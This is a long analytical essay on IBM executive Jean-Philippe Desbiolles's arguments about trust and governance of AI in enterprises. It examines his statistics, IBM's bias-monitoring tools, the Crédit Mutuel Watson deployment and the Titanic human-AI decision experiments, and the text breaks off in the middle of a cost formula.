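# Jean-Philippe Desbiolles on trust, ethics and governance of AI in enterprises

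## Trust as the condition for adopting AI: the argument of 2019

Jean-Philippe Desbiolles is a French executive at IBM who works mainly with banks and insurers. He has written two books on AI for general readers, one published in 2019 and *Human or AI? Who will decide the future?* in 2023. According to KEDGE BS Alumni's *Jean philippe desbiolles*, an undated profile by his business school's alumni association, he headed IBM's "cognitive business" department in Singapore, worked on global banking for the IBM Watson Group in New York, and later ran IBM's account with Crédit Mutuel, a French cooperative bank. The profile also lists his appointment as vice-president for AI business development in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. His latest post with a firm date is Managing Director, IBM Financial Services, the title given for his talk on 17 September 2024 in a conference listing, Artefact's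 *Jean-Philippe Desbiolles*. He often argues that AI in a company is a human matter before it is a technical one, and that it succeeds only where people trust it, learn to work with it and can explain its advice.

Transparency means openness about what an AI system is, what data it uses, what it is for and where it fails. Explainability is narrower. It is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a particular output. A bank can publish the purpose and data sources of its credit model and still be unable to give a customer a useful explanation of why it refused her loan. Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a system treats groups of people, so a gap between groups does not by itself prove bias. Data governance covers the rules and responsibilities for collecting, checking, storing, using and sharing data. IBM and Desbiolles prefer to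 read "AI" as "augmented intelligence", meaning technology that extends human judgement rather than replacing it.

IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023), a paper by the company's AI ethics board that does not credit Desbiolles, treats trust as an attribute of the relationship between a technology and its users, which may differ between groups of users. People can trust a machine too much and follow a wrong recommendation (automation bias), or trust it too little and reject a correct one (resistance). A company that simply raises trust in AI may therefore reduce resistance but increase automation bias.

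### The principles IBM had already adopted

When Desbiolles made his case in 2019, his employer, IBM, had already committed itself in writing to three principles for trust and transparency. The first is that AI should extend human intelligence, not replace it. The second is that data and insights belong to whoever created them, so in practice IBM's clients own their data and whatever IBM's systems derive from it. The third is that new technology must be transparent and explainable. IBM promises to make clear when and why its products apply AI, where the main data came from and how the company trained the system.

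These are a supplier's principles, and parts of them read that way. Under data ownership, IBM also argues that clients, not governments, should decide where their data sits. An earlier set, which Guru Banavar presented when he was IBM's chief science officer for cognitive computing, had no ownership principle. It listed purpose, transparency and "opportunity", a duty to help workers and students benefit from AI. A newer IBM version replaces ownership with "responsible data governance". Augmentation and transparency appear in all three lists, and Desbiolles built his own argument on those two.

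### From programming to learning

Desbiolles made that argument in February 2019, in an article on finance and AI for the *Annales des Mines*, a French journal series on industry and engineering. He starts from economic history, describing AI as a "general purpose technology" that, like steam, electricity or the internet, changes everything for everyone. He writes that professions based on expertise have now lost their relative protection, and that finance is directly exposed. He therefore prefers to call the change a human revolution, and an industrial one only in name.

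The rest of Desbiolles's argument depends on his definition of AI as a shift from programming to learning, and so from a deterministic world to a probabilistic one. In lending, for example, a programmed rule might refuse every loan whose repayments exceed a third of the applicant's income. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone can read the rule. A learning system extracts patterns from past loans and returns a likelihood, say an 87 per cent chance that this applicant will repay. Nobody wrote that number into the software, and some applicants who score 87 per cent will default even when the model works correctly.

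If the output is only probable, somebody has to judge it. Desbiolles does not make this link explicit, but he describes the new systems as "evidence based", meaning that they return the answer that appears most accurate together with the facts that support it. The employee can then exercise critical sense and free will before deciding. The systems can also use material that older software left aside, such as video, sound and handwritten documents, which he says makes up 80 per cent of all data. In risk and compliance work, he says, a system can process a two-hundred-page file in minutes, where a person needs hours.

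He then turns to customers, whose confidence banks had lost, in his account, by pushing products at them. An adviser with the evidence at hand could justify a recommendation by explaining why product A may suit this buyer better than product B. In the article, explanation is supposed to produce both the employee's trust in the machine and the customer's trust in the bank.

This is the most attractive part of the argument, but also the most hurried. Desbiolles treats evidence as built into the new systems, which is true of only some of them. A system that answers questions by searching documents can display the passages it found. A credit model that weighs forty variables has no such passages, so someone must add a separate method to estimate which variables counted most, and the result only approximates the model's workings. Desbiolles also cites no experiments on whether employees who see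 the evidence judge better.

Desbiolles then turns to adoption. AI still arouses fears, which he calls philosophical, ethical and human, and the systems push people out of their comfort zones by recommending things they had not thought of. Companies therefore need change management, which prepares staff for new ways of working. He is impatient with small trial projects because he thinks they neither speed up deployment nor lower the cost of the next project. He proposes instead a "Cognitive Factory" with four pillars: common methods, components that a large group can reuse, continuous improvement, and a programme for change management and human resources. He faults European education for concentrating on knowledge and calculation, where machines are furthest ahead, at the expense of teamwork, critical thinking and empathy.

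One of Desbiolles's closing maxims is that the more one uses an AI, the better it will be. If so, staff who avoid a system they distrust deprive the company of both its benefits and the data needed to improve it. But use improves a system only if someone records how its recommendations turned out, corrects the errors and retrains the model. A system that learns from uncorrected mistakes can get worse. Desbiolles partly acknowledges this when he writes that AI is anything but magic and that supervising its learning takes considerable work.

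In the book that followed in August, *L'IA sera ce que tu en feras* ("AI will be what you make of it"), Desbiolles (2019) promises ten golden rules in about 150 pages. The title comes from a line at the end of the article, with "we" changed to "you". In the library summary, which is partly in his own voice, he says he is tired of hearing that AI is either all-powerful or stupid. He complains that people theorise instead of acting, think about data but forget learning, and credit AI with magic when its performance depends on how they use it. The summary describes humans as the creators, trainers, supervisors and final beneficiaries of these systems. The emphasis is on responsibility and practice, much as in the article.

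### Where the 60 per cent came from

The article's one statistic on trust is Desbiolles's claim that 60 per cent of decision-makers name a lack of trust and transparency as the first obstacle to deploying AI successfully. He credits an October 2018 study by the IBM Institute for Business Value, the company's research arm. The underlying survey is probably the one in the institute's *Shifting toward Enterprise-grade AI*, dated September 2018, for which the institute and Oxford Economics questioned 5,001 executives in 18 industries.

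Its list of barriers does not include trust or transparency. A shortage of skills comes first at 63 per cent, followed by regulatory constraints at 60 per cent, up from 29 per cent two years earlier. Legal, security and privacy concerns about data are next at 55 per cent. The item closest to Desbiolles's subject, "organizational buy-in/readiness/cultural fit", is at 44 per cent.

The description of the 60 per cent figure seems to have changed before it reached Desbiolles. IBM said in its September 2018 announcement, carried in MC Press Online's *IBM Takes Major Step in Breaking Open the Black Box of AI*, that 60 per cent of enterprises "fear liability issues". A month later, IBM's *New open and scalable platform makes it easy to use AI* (2018) reported that 60 per cent "are hindered by concerns over trust and compliance". By February, transparency had replaced compliance, and the concern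 had become the first obstacle. The survey cannot support that ranking, because executives could evidently choose several barriers, since the percentages add up to far more than 100, and more of them chose skills.

Desbiolles may still be right about trust. A bank that cannot explain a decision to its supervisor has both a regulatory problem and a trust problem, and the share of executives who worried about buy-in rose from 36 to 44 per cent. But if this is the survey he meant, its best-supported finding is that companies lacked skilled people and feared the rules. His claim that trust comes first rests on his experience with clients, which may well be good evidence but is not survey data.

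### Could software correct bias in real time?

Right after citing the 60 per cent figure, Desbiolles offers the remedy. He writes that we now have the means to identify, qualify and correct the biases inherent in AI, in real time and across systems from different suppliers. He names no product there, but a footnote in the same passage cites an IBM text on AI OpenScale, a platform for monitoring AI models in use. His wording is close to that of the launch release, in which IBM said the tool could detect and address bias "as those applications are being run". IBM released the platform on 14 December 2018, as SiliconANGLE's *IBM rolls out new platform to address bias in AI decision making* (2018) reported, so it was about two months old when Desbiolles's article appeared.

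Murtha (2018), in *New IBM Tech Spots AI Bias, Explains Decision Making in Real Time*, wrote that IBM had "a lot to prove". The article recalled reports that the company's Watson system had recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments, a flaw IBM said it had since corrected.

IBM's later documentation makes it possible to see what the tool does. The customer first chooses a feature to watch, such as sex, then a monitored group, a reference group, the outcome that counts as favourable and a threshold. The basic measure, which IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* calls disparate impact, is a ratio:

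disparate impact = favourable rate in the monitored group ÷ favourable rate in the reference group

Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. This is below the common threshold of 0.80, so the software raises an alert. The bank would have had to approve at least 48 women to avoid it.

A second calculation, described in IBM's *Calculating fairness*, is meant to isolate the effect of sex itself. The software copies each woman's application, changes only the entry for sex, and runs the copy through the model. It does the same with the men's applications. The men's and women's pools then hold the same 200 applications, differing only in that entry. If the bank's model makes no use of sex, the copies get the same answers as the originals, so each pool has 102 approvals and the ratio is exactly 1.0. If instead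 55 of the women are approved as men and only 45 of the men are approved as women, the pools have 115 and 87 approvals, and the ratio falls to about 0.76.

The same bank can score 0.70 on the plain ratio and a perfect 1.0 on the balanced one. The plain ratio shows that women get fewer loans, while the balanced one shows whether the entry for sex changes the answer, so it will miss a model that reaches the same result through part-time work or a career break. IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations in Watson OpenScale* describes IBM's check for such indirect bias. The customer can name a field that the model never trained on, and the software tests that field for bias too, but someone has to think of the field first. ITPro's *IBM to snuff out AI bias with updated Watson OpenScale* reports that customers at first chose every monitored feature by hand, and that the update added recommended monitors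 for sex and ethnicity.

IBM's *Debiasing options* describes a correction procedure that uses a similar switch. A second model predicts which cases the original model is likely to treat in a biased way. For those cases, the software changes the sensitive entry from the minority to the majority value, runs the original model again and uses the new result. A woman whom the model would have accepted if she were recorded as a man is then accepted. The switch does not help her if the disadvantage comes through her career break.

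"Real time" also needs qualifying, because the fairness monitor runs once an hour over a set number of recent records, and the bank may have sent out its refusals by then. A bank could get a corrected answer to each request as it arrived, but only by connecting its own application to a separate service. Small numbers are also a problem, because a single decision can determine whether the monitor raises an alert. With ten applicants in each group, six approvals against four give a ratio of 0.67 and an alert, while six against five give 0.83 and no alert.

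A deeper problem is that no ratio of approvals can settle what fair treatment is. If the 60 men and 42 women are exactly the applicants who would repay, the model has approved every creditworthy applicant and made no mistakes, but the alert still goes off. To raise the ratio to 0.80, the bank must either lend to six women who will default or refuse eight men who would have repaid. Equal approval rates and equal treatment of creditworthy applicants are both reasonable ideas of fairness, but even a flawless model cannot satisfy both when repayment rates differ between groups.

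The ratio can also look perfect when the lending is bad. If the bank approves 50 men after careful study and 50 women chosen at random, the ratio is 1.0, but about half of the women who would have repaid are refused loans.

Repayment records are not neutral either. IBM noted in 2023 that a person whom a bank classes as a poor risk may be refused a loan and so have no chance to improve the record that led to the refusal. The bank sets the risk threshold, but a wrong refusal does it little harm and harms the applicant a great deal. Choosing between measures of fairness means deciding who should bear which errors, and people with authority over lending policy should make that decision.

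Desbiolles was right that by early 2019 a company could buy software to monitor a model in operation, flag certain gaps between groups and replace some outputs. But the phrase "the biases inherent in AI" covers far more than that. IBM, his employer, is more careful in the current wording of its principles, which concedes that bias "can never be fully eliminated". Four years after the article, IBM described industry adoption of fairness tools as lagging.

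IBM renamed the product Watson OpenScale and was still releasing new versions in 2025, according to IBM's *What's new and changed in Watson OpenScale*. Customers can install it separately or, according to IBM's *Watson OpenScale*, as part of watsonx.governance, a broader service that also covers generative AI. It still includes the correction function, but IBM leaves this off by default in new deployments.

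## From principles to company practice, 2022 to 2024

By 2022 Desbiolles was writing about how large companies could organise trust in AI, as well as why they needed it. In June, *AI@SCALE requires trust and adoption* (2022) appeared under his name on the website of the securities services arm of the French bank Societe Generale. He called adoption the "main blocker" for AI in business. In his view, adoption depends on people understanding what AI is, trusting the systems, and deciding objectively when to rely on a human, a machine or both.

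Much of the article repeats his 2019 argument, including the maxim that a system performs better the more people use it. He adds an "AI Trusted Framework" with three levers: enterprise governance, AI engineering, and culture and design. He writes that a company that uses all three will gain a competitive advantage, but that it has to show it is reducing the risk of bias through explainability, robustness and transparency.

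### What the three levers would require

Desbiolles names the levers in half a sentence and does not define them or say who should be in charge of each. He took his statistics from an IBM guide, the IBM Institute for Business Value's *L'éthique de l'IA en pratique* (the title of the French edition), which gives more detail and lists actions for each role in a company. The list does not use his headings, but most of the actions fit under them.

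For governance, IBM suggests that the board ratify the general direction, that a named executive or an ethics council take responsibility, and that the company set a risk threshold and regularly audit the models it builds or buys. For engineering, data scientists would examine the training data, set fairness thresholds, measure and reduce bias, document the model and build screens that explain its outputs. Culture and design would include workshops held well before anyone writes code, training for the staff who will use the system, and a way for them to object when it breaks the company's principles.

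In the lending example, an engineer can calculate the gap between men and women, but people may not notice that career breaks are leading to rejections until a loan officer feels free to complain.

Two of the levers, explainability and robustness, can also conflict. Desbiolles lists them as if a company could have both, but IBM warns in the guide that a company may have to trade one for the other, since a scoring rule that a customer can follow may predict repayment less accurately than a model with forty variables.

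Desbiolles then asks each company to "explicitly frame what ethics means in a specific context", including values, beliefs, accountability and well-being. This is sensible because companies make different commitments. Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale, for example, promises in its AI charter, *Pour une intelligence artificielle de confiance*, to keep pooling risk among its customers even when it personalises offers. A model that priced every customer's insurance separately might be accurate and still break that promise. However, a company that writes its own definition of ethics can choose one it already meets. The law sets a minimum, but Desbiolles does not say what every company's definition must contain, or who outside the company may challenge it.

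### Do uniform teams build biased systems?

His boldest claim, for which he cites no evidence, is that companies will go on creating bias "by design", even with the best tools and standards, unless the people who train AI reflect diversity of "beliefs, race, gender, etc."

The survey in the IBM guide confirms that AI teams are less diverse than the wider workforce. In the organisations surveyed, women made up 33 per cent of the workforce but 6 per cent of AI teams. For people from racial minorities the figures were 10 and 6 per cent, and for LGBTQ+ people 4 and 1 per cent. Sixty-eight per cent of organisations agreed that a diverse workforce matters for reducing bias. But IBM did not measure bias in the organisations' AI systems, so the survey does not show whether mixed teams build fairer ones. IBM linked team make-up to only one outcome, the financial return on AI projects. Companies with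 the smallest gender gap between their AI teams and their workforce reported slightly better returns.

Some sources of bias have little to do with who is on the team. In *Enjeux éthiques situés de l'IA*, Zacklad and Rouvroy list recruitment software that reproduced an existing bias towards men. They also describe how deep learning creates intermediate variables that are hard to spot and can stand in for attributes nobody entered. A gender-balanced team that trained a model on the same hiring records would get the same preference for men unless it looked for the bias and corrected it.

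A better argument for Desbiolles's view comes from the way people label data. Frantz Rublé headed Crédit Mutuel's technology subsidiary, Euro-Information, when it was teaching software to read customers' emails. In *La mise en place du cognitif au sein du Crédit Mutuel* (2018), he reports that two of the bank's experts, given the same message under the same conditions, interpreted it differently in one case out of five. The system has to learn from somebody's reading as the "right" answer, and people with similar lives may misread the same messages. Rublé does not say whether the disagreements followed age, sex or background, so this only suggests how team composition could matter.

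Diversity could matter in testing too, since a person who has taken a career break is probably more likely to think of checking for bias against career breaks. So it may well help a company notice bias, but "by design" goes too far. A uniform team that compares outcomes between groups will catch gaps that a mixed team will miss if it doesn't measure them.

### The survey behind the competitive advantage

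Desbiolles correctly reports two figures from the IBM study. In the survey, 75 per cent of executives saw ethics as a source of competitive differentiation, and fewer than 20 per cent strongly agreed that their organisation's AI ethics practice met or exceeded its stated principles. The institute and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,200 people, mostly executives, in 22 countries between May and July 2021. Respondents held 16 business and technology roles, in organisations whose revenue or budgets averaged just under 3 billion dollars.

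The 75 per cent figure is an opinion about the market. The public seems to have noticed little. In a separate IBM survey of 14,526 adults in July 2021, 41 per cent gave banks and other financial firms one of the top two grades for responsible use of technologies such as AI, slightly below the share for social networks. Average trust across industries had barely changed since 2018, although the executives estimated that their spending on AI ethics had doubled in that time.

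The figure of under 20 per cent counts only executives who strongly agreed, so it does not show that four companies in five were failing. IBM's comparison of promises with practice is more useful. It covered seven principles drawn up by the European Commission's expert group on AI. Between 50 and 59 per cent of organisations had endorsed each principle, and between 13 and 26 per cent had put it into practice. Executives were reporting on their own companies, and if they overstated what had been put into practice, the real gap is wider.

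### Watson at Crédit Mutuel

Crédit Mutuel is the best documented test of whether the gap between principles and practice can close. Desbiolles ran IBM's account there, so he is not a neutral source. The client is Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale, which unites most of the bank's regional federations and owns the CIC branch network.

In May 2015 IBM proposed that the two companies work together on the French version of Watson, its system for processing ordinary language. Rublé writes that the bank was convinced by Watson's use in cancer care, where the software displayed possible treatments with a confidence score and the doctor decided. The bank gave its final agreement on 29 December 2015, before the reports of unsafe recommendations emerged.

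The union Force Ouvrière objected in March 2016, before any branch had the tools. Its newsletter, InFOs' *Watson ou l'intelligence artificielle au service du business* (2016), put the cost at more than 20 million euros that year and several hundred million over the years to come. The union cited a forecast that AI could leave half of humanity out of work, but admitted that the scientist behind it had not revealed his method. Its better point was that management's slides for the works councils set no limits on what Watson might do. The union imagined a customer chatting with Watson about a savings plan and Watson offering to open the account. Management was also asking staff to write down, anonymously, the questions from which the system would learn.

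This was one union's view, and parts of Rublé's article two years later read like a reply to it. He writes that the adviser alone decides and that customers have no direct access to the tools. The email analyser, which the bank installed in 2,800 branches in the first half of 2017, identifies what a customer wants and how urgent the request is. If the customer asks for a transfer, it opens the right program and fills in some of the details, and the adviser approves the payment. A second tool, the virtual assistant, uses the bank's internal documents to answer advisers' questions. An adviser can ask "can my son drive my car?" without knowing that the insurance term is "occasional driver".

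The bank, Desbiolles's client, also refused to let the system learn directly from its users, so more use did not by itself make it better. Experts had labelled 10,000 anonymised emails to train the analyser, and they kept reviewing advisers' feedback before changing anything. Rublé says this was a choice rather than a technical limit, because 20,000 advisers have 20,000 ideas of what is urgent, and a system that learned from all of them would never reach a single answer.

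Rublé reports that the assistants gave a satisfactory answer about two-thirds of the time, significantly better than the old keyword search. More than 80 per cent of users were satisfied, and in 60 per cent of cases advisers found the right answer faster than before. These are the bank's own figures, without a published method, but Rublé is frank about the failures and says the tools will never answer every question correctly. IBM headed its page on the project *Expert service, 60% faster*. If that figure has the same origin as the bank's, IBM was less careful than Rublé, because being 60 per cent faster is a different and much larger claim than being faster in 60 per cent of cases.

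The union's worry about limits proved partly right. By September 2024 customers were asking the bank's virtual assistants more than 1.4 million questions, according to Artefact's *AI for Finance Summit* (2024), so the rule that kept the tools away from customers no longer applied. There is no sign so far of the mass job losses. The group had 77,000 employees in mid-2024 and 80,215 in its figures for 2025, but it was also expanding in Germany, and the totals don't show how work in the branches changed.

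### The Cognitive Factory and the bank's data

In 2017 the bank set up the Cognitive Factory, a team of about sixty, to find new uses for Watson and implement them. Desbiolles's client already had this team when he recommended a "Cognitive Factory" to readers of the *Annales des Mines* in 2019. The team's head, Laurent Prud'hon, shared Desbiolles's dislike of small trials. "We said it will work, it has to work," Prud'hon recalled in an account IBM published during the pandemic, when the team had grown to more than 150 people.

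Crédit Mutuel and IBM widened their agreement in 2018. FinTech Futures' *Crédit Mutuel turns to IBM for major digital revamp* reported that Watson would serve all the bank's business lines, including consumer credit, health insurance, and risk and compliance. Mistakes in these areas can harm a customer far more than a misdirected email. The deal also included IBM's cloud services, which made it important to know where customers' data would be stored.

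The bank sets this out most fully in the charter it adopted in 2024. The bank carries out 99 per cent of its processing in its own data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe, on software whose security and updates it controls. It allows the remaining 1 per cent for exceptional cases, such as an indispensable tool that it can neither develop nor buy in a form it can host. It also promises to use only personal data that is proven to be useful, not to sell customers' data for marketing, and to keep a central register through which people can audit every AI system it uses.

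The hosting rule is substantive because it keeps the data from the supplier. But a model hosted in a secure data centre in France can still learn from unrepresentative records, and the charter is vaguer about that risk. The bank promises to choose training data carefully and run the checks needed for equal treatment, without naming a measure or a threshold.

### Hours saved and a platform for trust

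The partners mainly publicised the hours saved, but their figures are hard to reconcile. IBM wrote that the email analyser saved more than two minutes on each of 7 million emails a month, which comes to about 233,000 hours a month, or 2.8 million a year. In a press release that June, Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale (2024) said AI had saved its 25,000 advisers nearly 1 million hours of administrative work in 2023. Three months later, the figure given at Artefact's conference was 2.4 million hours, with no period stated. IBM may have applied a saving on some emails to all of them, and the conference figure may have covered several years or more staff. The bank's figure is the lowest and the most clearly dated, and it works out at about 40 hours per adviser for the year, a little over a working week.

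In February 2023 Desbiolles, Prud'hon and an IBM colleague, Carolina Camacho, presented an "AI Trust Platform" at the World AI Cannes Festival. According to the festival's programme, *AI & Trust at the core with Crédit Mutuel* (2023), the platform "will ensure transparency, explainability and fairness without forgetting human oversight". IBM and Crédit Mutuel were still building it six years after the first AI tools had reached the bank's branches, when dozens of uses were already in service. The bank may have had other controls in the meantime, but building the platform so late fits poorly with Desbiolles's view that companies should "implement trust at the core".

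In June 2024 the bank announced that it would develop 35 further uses of AI, drawing on its own work and IBM's watsonx, and that watsonx.governance would help it apply the charter. In the release, Rublé spoke of ethical and trustworthy AI, and Desbiolles said the pillars of the partnership were technological innovation, faster transformation and the development of talent.

That September he took part in Artefact's panel with Damien Ernst, the bank's deputy chief information officer. According to the organisers' summary, the bank had by then adopted watsonx to monitor its models for transparency, compliance and adherence to ethical principles. The summary attributes few remarks to individual speakers, but it credits IBM with the point that trust drives adoption and return on investment, and Desbiolles was IBM's only representative. The summary gives no example of a biased or faulty model that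 the monitoring had detected.

Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale later published results on oversight in its *Rapport du Comité de mission* (2026), the annual report of the committee that monitors the bank's social commitments. At the end of 2025, every AI project entered on the central platform had human supervision. Each project team must complete a questionnaire based on the charter and supply evidence. Customers can reach an adviser when an AI system malfunctions, and the bank says that a human always makes the final decision.

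This is more than most of the organisations in IBM's survey could report, but the 100 per cent figure covers a sample of projects in service or being prepared for it. The bank had also not yet finished its system for tracing whether projects comply with the charter. KPMG, one of the bank's auditors, reviewed the commitments and found no significant anomaly, but it gave only "limited assurance", which involves fewer checks than a full audit opinion. The bank had undertaken to show that supervision exists. The report's pages on AI contain no error rates, no comparison of outcomes between groups of customers, and no count of how often advisers overrule a suggestion.

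### Ethics from a supplier

Critics of corporate AI ethics speak of "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to look responsible without changing the business. Zacklad and Rouvroy develop this criticism without discussing IBM or Crédit Mutuel. They argue that most ethical reviews take the technology as given and soften its effects with minor technical fixes. They want the people affected to have full information and a real part in choosing projects, designing them and governing their use. They do not count asking customers how satisfied they are as participation, because they consider it marketing.

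Desbiolles's argument that trust brings banks returns is open to the charge of self-interest, because IBM sells products and services meant to build that trust. At Crédit Mutuel, IBM supplied Watson, helped to staff the Cognitive Factory, worked on the trust platform and then provided the software that monitors the models. IBM's own survey also indicates that suppliers benefit commercially from being seen as ethical. About three-quarters of the executives said they considered ethics when choosing partners and suppliers, and more than half said they would pay more to a company they judged ethical.

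A control can be useful even when there is a commercial motive behind it. Outsiders cannot inspect systems that a bank has never listed, and a register with evidence attached gives auditors and regulators a starting point. The bank also holds the data and runs the software on its own machines, so IBM does not have final control. As a cooperative, the bank can claim some of the participation that Zacklad and Rouvroy ask for. Its "parliament" of elected members and employees adopted the charter. The committee that helped draft it has equal numbers of employees, elected representatives and outside experts.

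The reply has merit, but it applies more to how the rules are written than to how they are enforced. Only 6.3 million of the group's 31.7 million customers are members, and approving a charter is very different from choosing or rejecting a particular credit model. Under the charter, the bank's own experts evaluate the models, while outside experts give an opinion on whether the arrangements comply. Outsiders can therefore confirm that Crédit Mutuel has a fairness procedure, but they have no published figures to check whether its models treat customers fairly.

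## Who should decide, the person or the machine: experiments and the 2023 book

In his 2022 article for Societe Generale, Desbiolles argued that AI should decide some cases, people should decide others alone, and the two must collaborate on the rest. He rejected both the idea that people must be at the centre of every decision and the idea that machines should take over because they outperform us at many things. He wanted companies to "objectivise" the choice of who decides, but he did not explain how. IBM researchers had been trying to measure this since at least 2020, in work they later called ObjectivAIze, with the passengers of the Titanic as their test case.

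Desbiolles's second book, *Humain ou IA ?*, begins with the Titanic too. Desbiolles and Grégoire Colombet (2023), who also worked at IBM, ask whether William T., aged 39 and travelling alone in second class, survived the wreck. The question comes from an experiment with 150 people and an AI to find out how people decide when given an algorithm's recommendation. According to the publisher's description, the experiment showed that it is better to combine people and AI than to set them against each other. The description gives no success rates to show how much better.

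### What the Titanic experiments found

Most women in first and second class on the Titanic survived, and most men in second and third class died, so a player who knows this can correctly predict many passengers' fates without help. First-class men are harder to predict, so it is reasonable to follow the algorithm for them. The decision is more awkward when the algorithm lists a third-class man as a survivor, because the player must choose between the general pattern and the algorithm.

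*ObjectivAIze* (Baudel, Verbockhaven, Cousergue and colleagues, 2021) reports that people working alone were right 72 per cent of the time, the algorithm 75 per cent, and people who saw the algorithm's recommendation 76 per cent. A person and an algorithm can be more accurate together than either is alone if they make mistakes about different passengers.

The gain over unaided people is fairly solid, but the gain over the algorithm is only one passenger in a hundred. The project's slides, *ObjectivAIze* (2021), give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 75.3 to 76.8 per cent for people with advice, and the lower end is barely above the algorithm's score. The advantage over the algorithm disappeared with a better algorithm that was right 80 per cent of the time. The slides give a ratio of 0.977 between the joint score and that algorithm's, which implies that people with advice were right about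 78 per cent of the time. That was better than people alone, but they would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation.

Wrong advice also "degraded the quality of decisions by 5%", according to the abstracts of both the 2021 paper and its preprint, *Addressing Cognitive Biases in Augmented Business Decision Systems* (2020). Neither abstract gives the baseline or specifies whether the figure means percentage points. The natural comparison is with unaided people judging the same passengers. If that is the baseline and the figure is in points, wrong advice on a quarter of the passengers lowered the overall score by 1.25 points. People with advice still finished 3.7 points ahead, so correct advice would have added between six and seven points on the other three-quarters.

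A second experiment compared five ways of presenting the advice. People who saw it only on request were better at rejecting wrong recommendations, but their success rate was 76.55 per cent, against 76.51 with the ordinary display. They must therefore have rejected more good advice as well, which is the harmful kind of resistance. Because the optional display changes which mistakes people make, a company should choose it only if following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a correct one. For raw performance, the slides favour a version that forced people to acknowledge the advice, but its success rate was 76.60 per cent, which is hardly enough of an improvement to justify redesigning a screen.

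The percentages come from Baudel and colleagues, and it is uncertain whether theirs is the experiment in the book. The best clue is a set of podcast notes by Kaleky (2023), in *IBM's Breakthrough in AI-Human Collaboration*. Before the pandemic, according to the notes, Colombet was frustrated that companies made so little use of AI, and he worked with a partner called "Thomas" to show that people and AI together did better than either alone. This led in 2021 to an IBM product, AI Decision Coordination, which Colombet went on to run. Thomas Baudel was its chief technology officer, so the book probably draws on his work or on a rerun of it. But the notes mention neither the book nor the Titanic, and neither Desbiolles nor Colombet is among the paper's five authors.

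### Do professionals do better?

The players needed no training, their mistakes harmed nobody, and they could not look up anything beyond the passenger's record. In *IN-THE-LOOP / ON-THE-LOOP*, a talk to French financial specialists, Baudel (2023) says people are better than algorithms at using context, looking for outside information and adapting their criteria. The Titanic task allows little of this, so it may understate what an experienced analyst could add.

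Studies of professionals are not very encouraging, though. In *Believing or doubting*, Barot (2024) reviews several for LINC, the research laboratory of the French data protection authority. In a 2021 psychiatry study, clinicians chose treatments with or without a system's recommendation. Both groups did about equally well, but worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, clinicians who saw its advice did worse than those who did not.

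In another study, doctors rated advice labeled "AI" or "human", although a human had written all of it. The most expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labeled "AI". Their diagnoses still got better or worse with the quality of the advice, whatever its label. A company that surveys people about their trust in a machine may therefore misjudge how much the machine influences them.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts followed the AI and moved their estimate across a 25 per cent threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Such errors occurred in about 7 per cent of assessments with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed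 to make them larger. The ratio of 29 to 38 depends on how often the AI was wrong, so it is weak evidence about medical AI in general. Still, the experiment shows that expertise does not reliably protect against automation bias.

People also resist algorithms. Barot describes a 2015 forecasting experiment in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose human forecasts, even though these had up to twice the error. People seem to forgive a colleague's mistake more easily than a machine's. The experiment supports Desbiolles's view that distrust is harmful.

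### Sorting cases by confidence score

AI Decision Coordination is IBM's attempt to turn these findings into a rule. As *AI Decision Coordination sample assets and notebooks* explains, the company first collects past cases, each with the correct answer according to experts, the decision its staff made, the model's decision and the model's confidence score. The software then compares how well the staff and the model performed at different levels of confidence and recommends who should handle future cases. The figures below are invented to show how this works for a bank that screens payments for fraud.

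| Model's estimate that an alert is real | Model alone is right | Analyst alone is right | Analyst with model is right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 97% | 92% | 95% | Model |
| 40–60% | 55% | 71% | 68% | Analyst |
| 70–80% | 75% | 74% | 79% | Both |

This is close to what Desbiolles asked for in 2022, and much better than deciding by instinct or by rank. It also corrects a common reading of Baudel's results, because each company has to find its own range of algorithm accuracy in which collaboration is useful. In his talk, Baudel puts the range at 70 to 80 per cent. Below that range the algorithm misleads people, and above it people make the algorithm's results worse. But unaided players were right 72 per cent of the time. If a bank's analysts are right 90 per cent of the time, an algorithm that is right 75 per cent of the time may be of little help to them.

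One worry is that the model may be poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match its record. For example, it might be right in only 80 per cent of the cases it scores at 90 per cent. This matters less than one might expect, because the method compares actual results and so would use the 80 per cent figure. The method does need enough past cases at each confidence level, and correct answers to compare them with. Crédit Mutuel's experts disagreed about one email in five, which shows that correct answers can be hard to establish.

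Changing data is a more serious problem. Baudel himself says that algorithms handle novelty and exceptions badly, and fraudsters have an incentive to try new methods. The model may give a new kind of fraud a very low score because it resembles an ordinary payment. The rule then leaves the case to the model, so no analyst sees it.

The method also assumes that each case has a correct answer, such as whether a passenger survived or a payment is fraudulent. LINC (2024) argues that automated systems are unsuited to decisions that must take account of ethics, social context and long-term effects, as in a court of law. A success rate cannot determine who should make those decisions.

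### Fifty thousand alerts a day

Baudel illustrates the savings with a bank that handles 1.5 million transactions a day. Fixed rules flag 50,000 of them, and an analyst spends 16 seconds on each. A model then discards 30 per cent of the alerts and sends 6 per cent straight to a second review, which leaves 64 per cent for the analysts:

50,000 × 16 seconds ≈ 222 hours a day

32,000 × 16 seconds ≈ 142 hours a day

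The bank saves 80 hours a day at the first stage, equivalent to ten people working eight hours each. The second review covers 5,000 transactions at about 20 minutes each, or 1,667 hours of work. In Baudel's example the model reduces these to 4,500, saving another 167 hours, about twice as much as at the first stage. The total work falls by about 13 per cent, because the 36 per cent reduction on the slide applies only to the quicker first review.

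At the end of all this the bank finds three or four actual frauds a day. That makes the success rate a poor measure, since a model that dismissed every alert would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time and catch nobody. The costs of the two possible errors have to enter the calculation. A review is worth its cost if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

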